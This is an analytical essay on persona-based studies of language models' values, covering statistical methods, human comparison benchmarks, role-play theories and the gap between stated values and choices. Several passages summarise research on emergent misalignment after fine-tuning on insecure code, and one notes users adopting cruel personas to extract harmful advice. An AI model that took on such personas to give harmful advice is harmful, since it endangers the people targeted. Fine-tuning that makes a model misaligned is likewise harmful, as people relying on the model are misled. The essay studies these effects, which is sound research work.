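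Even with an effect of 1.42, the ratings of Orthodox and non-religious personas overlap a good deal. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen answer from a non-religious persona would be higher than one from an Orthodox persona about 16% of the time. Religion accounts for only around 15% of the variation in the Tradition answers, so a persona's religion alone does not reliably predict its rating.

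### What a fair comparison needs

A multilevel model can estimate all the attributes together and take into account that answers from one persona are related. For persona $p$, item $q$ and language model $m$, a simple version is

$$y_{pqm} = \mu_{qm} + r_p + h_p + s_p + a_p + e_{pqm}.$$

Here $\mu_{qm}$ is that language model's average rating of the item, and $r_p$, $h_p$ and $s_p$ are the effects of the persona's religion, ethnicity and sex. The term $a_p$ covers everything else about the persona, and $e_{pqm}$ is the remaining variation. The analysis estimates a standard deviation for the effects of each attribute. Unlike the largest pairwise difference, this standard deviation does not automatically grow with the number of categories.

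The model also pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall average. Suppose that religions truly differ with a standard deviation of 0.3, that personas of the same religion differ with a standard deviation of 1, and that six personas of one religion average 0.5 points above the rest. The best estimate of that religion's effect is then

$$0.5 \times \frac{6 \times 0.3^2}{6 \times 0.3^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.18.$$

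With 25 personas it would be about 0.35, because the larger group provides better evidence.

Every effect should be reported with a confidence interval, and the analysis should correct for the number of tests. The categories within Lee and colleagues' three attributes form 44 pairs, so comparing them on ten dimensions takes 440 tests. If none of the attributes had any effect, about 22 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0001. Choosing a few comparisons in advance, such as non-religious against religious personas on Tradition, keeps the correction small.

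A plot with one dot for each persona, grouped by religion and coloured by sex, would show much of what the averages hide. Readers could see whether all the non-religious personas score low or only some do, and whether the difference between men and women reverses from one group to another. If each persona answered more than once, short vertical lines could show the spread of its ratings.

### What a macro-level trend can predict

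A macro-level trend can be used to predict the average score of new personas, provided that the same rule generates them and the model, prompt and settings stay the same. Predictions for an individual persona are much less precise. For example, GPT-4o's centred score for Benevolence averaged +0.59 over the first set of 200 personas, and its value scores typically had a standard deviation of about 0.7 across personas. If Benevolence varies that much, the average for another 200 personas should lie between about 0.45 and 0.73, while the score of one new persona could lie anywhere between about −0.8 and +2.0.

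Benevolence had the highest average of GPT-4o's ten values, and it would almost certainly be near the top again with new personas from the same generator. But by this estimate, about one persona in five would rate benevolence below the average of that persona's own answers.

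## Whether stable answers show the model's own values

When Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered in character, more than 90% of their ratings strongly agreed that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. From results like this, Lee and colleagues infer that language models have "strong internal biases and value preferences". The inference needs five premises:

1. The personas describe people who would answer the question differently.
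2. The model uses the persona description when it answers.
3. The pooled answers lean the same way whichever random personas the researcher draws.
4. The lean does not come from something else that stayed constant, such as the template or the answer scale.
5. A lean that comes from the model is a value and not just a habit of answering questionnaires.

The agreement between the three persona sets is good evidence that the lean persists across new random draws. It doesn't test the other four premises. Several explanations that contradict one of those premises would produce equally stable answers, and more than one of these explanations may be true.

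| Explanation for the stable answers | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Real people from all these groups would agree too | Matched human groups differ as little as the personas do |
| The description contains too little about the person's outlook | Adding relevant beliefs moves the ratings |
| The model plays roles poorly | The ratings stay the same even when the description states the opposite belief |
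| The scale has a ceiling | The ratings spread out on harder items, such as a choice between an animal's welfare and a family's income |
| The model gives the socially approved answer | An item's stability depends on how respectable the answer is, whatever its dimension |
| Safety training fixes the reply | The same personas give more varied ratings in a version of the model without that training |

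Safety training can explain stable answers without the model holding the values they express only if it affects how the model answers questionnaires and little else. If the training made a model avoid cruelty in everything it did, it would have given the model a value.

### What matched groups of people would answer

Nearly everyone may think it very wrong to hurt a defenceless animal. The stable rating then counts as inertia only if matched human groups differ more than the simulated ones. A simple measure is

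$$\text{relative spread} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the simulated groups' averages}}{\text{standard deviation of the human groups' averages}}.$$

A ratio below 1 indicates inertia, and a ratio above 1 means the model exaggerates the differences between groups. Suppose 90% of a model's answers strongly agree with the animal item in every religious group. If the human shares range from 88% to 92%, the model is about right. If they range from 55% to 90%, the model misses a real difference. A survey with 100 people per group could distinguish these cases, because a share of 90% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. The researcher should subtract chance variation from both standard deviations before dividing.

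The comparison has to use group averages because people who share even a dozen attributes still disagree. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of $s$ and background explains a share $R^2$ of their variance, the group averages have a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{R^2}$. With $s = 1$ point and $R^2 = 0.05$, this is only 0.22 points.

A share of 5% is realistic for many judgments. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten collections of subjective ratings, such as how toxic a tweet is or how acceptable an action is. The raters' recorded background explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. For Americans' presidential votes, recorded background explained 72% of the variance, but that background included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. These percentages are probably somewhat low, because the analysis ignored interactions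 between attributes and some collections recorded few attributes.

Hu and Collier then had language models answer 21 election survey questions using personas based on 600 real respondents. The models predicted the human answers better on questions where people's backgrounds explained more of the variance. One of the best models captured 81% of the variance that a regression on the same background could explain. When background explained less than 10%, the personas often didn't help predict the answers at all. The models date from 2023, but the result still matters for study design. On a question where background hardly matters, a model's answers will barely change across personas, whether it is simulating people accurately or is insensitive to the personas. A value study therefore needs some questions on which human groups are known to differ strongly, to check that the personas can change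 the model's answers at all.

Personas substantially changed the answers of the models that Costa and colleagues tested. The models' Harm ratings varied between personas with a standard deviation of 0.63 on average, compared with the human benchmark of 0.22 points. But PersonaHub personas describe occupations and convictions instead of census groups, so their human benchmark should be higher. Neither Costa and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues compared their personas with matched human groups, although the PVQ-RR data of Schwartz and Cieciuch could provide part of that comparison.

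The human answers in Huang and colleagues' study come from only 47 Americans and are not divided by group, but they give some idea of how much individuals vary. Correlations between pairs of participants' value profiles ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, while almost all pairs of the ten models correlated above 0.85 on the PVQ-40. Part of this difference arises because each person filled in the questionnaire once, whereas each model's profile is an average of 50 runs. The average person and the average model ranked the values similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. If a model's pooled ranking resembles the human one, it is therefore weak evidence of anything peculiar to that model.

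Disagreement within the population is harder for models to reproduce. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, 2026) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge whether somebody behaved wrongly. They compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. GPT models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and by about 34 points where people were almost evenly split. Part of this increase comes from the measure itself, because a model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do.

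Even when each answer was assigned a random age and gender, in proportions taken from the forum's users, the models' answers were about as far from the human ones as those of Claude models without personas, at 28 points. So the models' verdicts were too uniform where people disagreed. This is evidence that the models tend to keep their verdicts when the persona changes, although age and gender may also be poor predictors of anyone's verdict.

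### Thin descriptions and poor acting

Russo and colleagues also tried a prompt with more relevant content. They recorded which values people mentioned when discussing similar topics, sampled a small set of these values for each answer, and told the model to judge with them in mind. The average error fell to 8 points, compared with 22 for the best earlier method, which pooled the answers of several models. In the most divisive dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5. The error also fell on 300 new dilemmas, from 24 points to 11.

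Profiles built from broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, did not improve the results, so adding variety to the prompt was not enough. Models could reach the less popular verdict when the prompt included a suitable reason for it. This supports the view that demographic personas contain too little information, at least for dilemmas of this kind.

Even a short persona description can change a rating. In Costa and colleagues' study, models averaged 4.11 on Harm with no persona and 2.91 as a sceptical statistician, a drop of 1.2 points on a supposedly firm concern.

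Huang and colleagues tested role-playing more directly. They asked four models either to pick the action that best expressed a given value or to act as a person who strongly holds that value. The models picked the intended action 88.7% of the time under the first instruction and somewhat less often under the second. Gemini's accuracy fell most, by 3.9% on average and by 6.6% for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance". But a person who values achievement doesn't choose the most ambitious action every time, so some of the decline may reflect accurate role-playing. Huang and colleagues also report drops of up to 10% on questions that a model had first answered correctly. That figure is inflated because it leaves out answers that changed from wrong to right.

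In either case, the models adopted a stated value most of the time. Poor acting is therefore unlikely to explain ratings that hardly move, at least in models as capable as these. A direct test would be to add "You see nothing wrong with hurting animals" to a few personas. If the rating stayed at "strongly agree", the model would be ignoring or overriding the description. If it fell, the original personas contained no reason to disagree.

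Researchers with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, can also check whether it registers the persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* did this with 1,000 persona descriptions in Qwen3-235B. At each layer, it estimated how many independent directions the personas' activations varied along, using

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

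where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. Two directions with equal variance give a value of 2, and variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the value in the final layer was 10.5% below that of the original model, which suggests that the model distinguished its personas less finely. The effect was small in most other layers, and each kind of fine-tuning was run only once.

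A value study could use the same method to examine stable ratings. If a devout farmer and a secular teacher produce nearly identical activations, the descriptions have had little effect on the model. If the activations differ clearly but both ratings are 5, the model has encoded the difference and still given the same answer. Even then, the researcher would not know whether the model used the description to answer this question.

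### Ceilings and approved answers

GPT-4o Mini gave Harm the maximum rating of 5.00 without a persona, so no persona could raise it. If such ceilings explained most of the stability, models with higher baselines should have moved less. In Costa and colleagues' published values, baseline Harm and susceptibility on Harm correlate at only about −0.19 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is excluded for its doubtful baseline. Llama 4 Scout moved least, although its baseline of 4.12 left it more room to rise than most models had. With 14 models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be as strong as −0.65.

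Items that set harm against something else people care about would be more informative. Two personas who both choose "strongly agree" that hurting animals is wrong may disagree about a medical experiment on mice. If ratings still barely varied on such items, the ceiling would no longer be a good explanation.

People also tend to choose answers that make them look good. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* cites work by Aadesh Salecha and colleagues (2024) that reports a similar bias in language models answering personality questionnaires. A model might condemn cruelty to animals because it holds that value or because the answer looks good, and its response to the animal item doesn't show which.

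Researchers could ask people to rate how respectable each answer is and compare items within a dimension. If the model values avoiding harm, its answers to Harm items should be stable even when some people would disapprove of them. If it instead favors respectable answers, stability should also appear on Authority and Purity items that have a respectable answer. Lee and colleagues report that about half of the answers endorsed teaching children respect for authority, while over 70% endorsed compassion for people who suffer. Without respectability ratings, these figures fit both explanations.

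### Which stage of training produced the lean

Lee and colleagues suggest that both stages of training contribute. Predicting the next word favours the dominant views in the training text, much of which comes from Western sources that put individual rights above loyalty and authority. Training on human preferences then rewards answers that are safe and fair, and the people who judge the answers have their own norms. Both hypotheses are plausible, but Lee and colleagues tested only finished models, in which the two influences are mixed.

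Costa and colleagues try to separate the effects of the first stage of training from those of later training by comparing six model families from different developers. Model family accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness, measured on a logarithmic scale, and 54% of the variation in susceptibility, though the second figure is not statistically significant ($p = 0.137$). They attribute robustness to later training and infer that susceptibility comes mainly from the first stage, in which developers use similar text.

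Fifteen models are too few to support such a sharp division. Sorting 15 models into six groups at random would account for about 36% of the variation on average, so 54% is compatible with no family effect and also with a substantial one. Models from the same developer also share other things besides their later training, such as the selection of training text and the design of the network, and any of these could produce a strong family effect on robustness.

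*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* provides better evidence because it changes the training of a given model. Fine-tuning four models on insecure code raised their susceptibility by an average of 70%, with increases ranging from 37% to 112%. Susceptibility can therefore change after the first stage of training. The inference about its origin could still hold in a weaker form if ordinary later training has little effect on susceptibility. For example, fine-tuning on harmless medical advice lowered it by only 2% in one model and 13% in another.

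Robustness fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. This supports the claim that later training affects robustness, but most of the loss occurred even when the data were harmless. When repeated ratings differed after secure-code training, they usually differed by one point, whereas about half to three quarters of the unstable cases after insecure-code training spanned two points or more.

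A researcher could look for the source of the lean on Harm by giving the same personas to a model before and after each stage of its later training, and measuring lean and spread separately. If the base model already rated Harm highly, the lean would come from the text it was trained on. If the ratings varied widely between personas before preference training and hardly at all after it, that training would have produced the inertia.

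### Whether assistants are the right models to ask

Minwoo Kang (2026) argues in *User Simulation via Language Models* that instruction-tuned assistants are unsuitable for imitating people. In Kang's view, a base model, which has only learned to continue text, retains a "mixture of voices" from the many people who wrote its training data, and later training narrows this mixture to one helpful and polite style. On this account, many reported failures of simulated respondents result from asking an assistant to act as someone else.

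Kang compared base and instruction-tuned models from seven families on five collections of conversations. The base models produced more varied text and predicted more accurately what people wrote. Kang's method gives a base model an identity by generating a first-person life story, which the model then continues with answers to a survey. These stories brought the answers closer to those of Pew respondents than earlier persona methods did, including for under-represented groups.

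Base models are trained to predict human text, so they can be expected to do it better. That does not settle whether they reproduce differences in values, and people who write web text are an unrepresentative sample. Direct comparisons also give mixed evidence. In the model pairs that Zhou and colleagues tested, later training made models respond more strongly to personas, but not always more accurately.

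Testing assistants is reasonable for Lee and colleagues' question, since most people use assistants, but their conclusion should then be about assistants and not language models in general. They warn that such models need scrutiny and adjustment before use where balanced outputs matter. A simulated opinion poll is one such use. In other uses, inertia is an advantage. If a user gave a chatbot a cruel persona to get advice on hurting somebody, an assistant that kept its concern about harm would be safer than one that took on the persona completely.

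### One speaker or many characters

The phrase "the model's own values" implies that there is somebody behind the roles. Murray Shanahan and colleagues reject this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They compare a chat model to a performer in improvised theatre, with no script and no fixed part. Many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and the model's next words could come from any of them. Each reply narrows the range. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes the usual character as something like a helpful assistant, and notes that a user can rewind a conversation and let it develop differently.

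On this view, the no-persona baseline shows the values of the default character, and a persona study shows what many other characters have in common. Lee and colleagues would call that common tendency the model's own. A defender of the role-play view could reply that the tendency only describes the range of characters available to the model. Similarly, a novelist whose characters are all kind to animals may care about animals, or may only know people who are kind to them.

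The disagreement is partly about words, but it also suggests an experiment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes the persona selection model, a theory by researchers at Anthropic that the first stage of training teaches a model many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If the assistant's values influence the other roles, personas should drift towards its answers, especially on subjects that its training emphasised. If the available characters are simply alike, personas should already favour the same answers in the base model, which has not had the later training.

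Existing results are not enough to tell which of these possibilities is correct. In the political study by Bernardelle and colleagues, the personas' positions were not centred on the models' own, which is evidence against the models' positions simply leaking into the personas. The personas that Kovač and colleagues studied became more alike as conversations grew longer, which is consistent with the models gradually returning to a default character.

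Debates put more pressure on a persona than a single question does. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, had AI agents debate 131 dilemmas about relationships. The agents' personas varied in age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality. These attributes affected the agents' first positions and the outcomes of the debates. Ideology and personality had the strongest influence. Agents with liberal or open personas reached agreement more often. As debates went on, the agents became more confident and appealed less to emotion and credibility.

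A persona can therefore affect how a position changes as well as where it starts. The strong influence of ideology and personality is further evidence that demographic descriptions leave out much of what matters. Agreement at the end of a debate is harder to interpret, because two copies of an agreeable model may converge whatever their personas. A researcher could investigate this by giving each agent the value questionnaire before and after the debate. If an agent's ratings moved towards its opponent's, that would suggest persuasion, whereas if both agents' ratings moved towards the no-persona baseline, that would suggest they were losing their roles.

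### Whether stated values predict choices

A value should influence decisions as well as questionnaire ratings. Huang and colleagues compared each model's PVQ-40 profile with the values expressed in the actions it chose in the Reddit scenarios. The correlation was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. They call this mismatch between ratings and choices a "knowledge-action gap". The models ranked self-direction, universalism and benevolence highest on the questionnaire, but these priorities did not predict their choices well.

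The gap is less certain than it seems because each profile contains only ten values, and with ten points any correlation below 0.63 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Testing ten models adds little information because their choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or higher. The difference between 0.32 and 0.41 is therefore no evidence that models are less consistent than people.

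The available actions may also explain much of the result. People's average choices correlated at 0.99 with the models' choices, which suggests that some options were better advice. Someone who loves excitement may still choose to keep an emergency fund. The near-perfect agreement between American and Chinese models is therefore weaker evidence about their values, since models would agree on sensible options whatever their values were.

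Comparing respondents with one another would largely avoid this problem. The test would be whether people who rate security higher than others also choose the secure action more often. Every respondent faces equally attractive options on average, so the attractiveness of an option could not create a correlation between ratings and choices. Persona studies suit this test well. If personas with high Tradition ratings made no more traditional choices than the rest, the ratings would describe little more than how the model fills in questionnaires.

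The bachelor's thesis *Exploring the value-action gap* (Lakerveld, 2026) tested six open models with twelve personas defined by cultural and political beliefs. The models rated a value and then chose an action in a related dilemma. Moderate personas reduced the distance between rating and action for one Qwen model from 0.64 to 0.38, on a scale where 2 is the largest possible distance. But moderate personas tend to give middling answers to both questions, which shortens the distance even if the answers are unrelated. Whether the value and the action pointed in the same direction is a better measure, and by that measure moderate personas sometimes did worse than no persona.

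Personas with extreme but consistent beliefs matched in direction most often. Many real people combine beliefs from opposite camps, such as faith in God and support for abortion, but personas that did so helped much less, and in GPT-OSS 20B they increased the distance from 0.56 to 0.65.

Even when a model makes a choice in a written scenario, it is only stating what it would do. Tasks in which the model has to act and nobody mentions values would give stronger evidence. For example, a farmer could ask for advice on cutting costs when the cheapest method is cruel to the animals. If a model that condemns cruelty under almost every persona also recommended against that method, or at least mentioned the suffering, its questionnaire answers would have predicted something about its behaviour.
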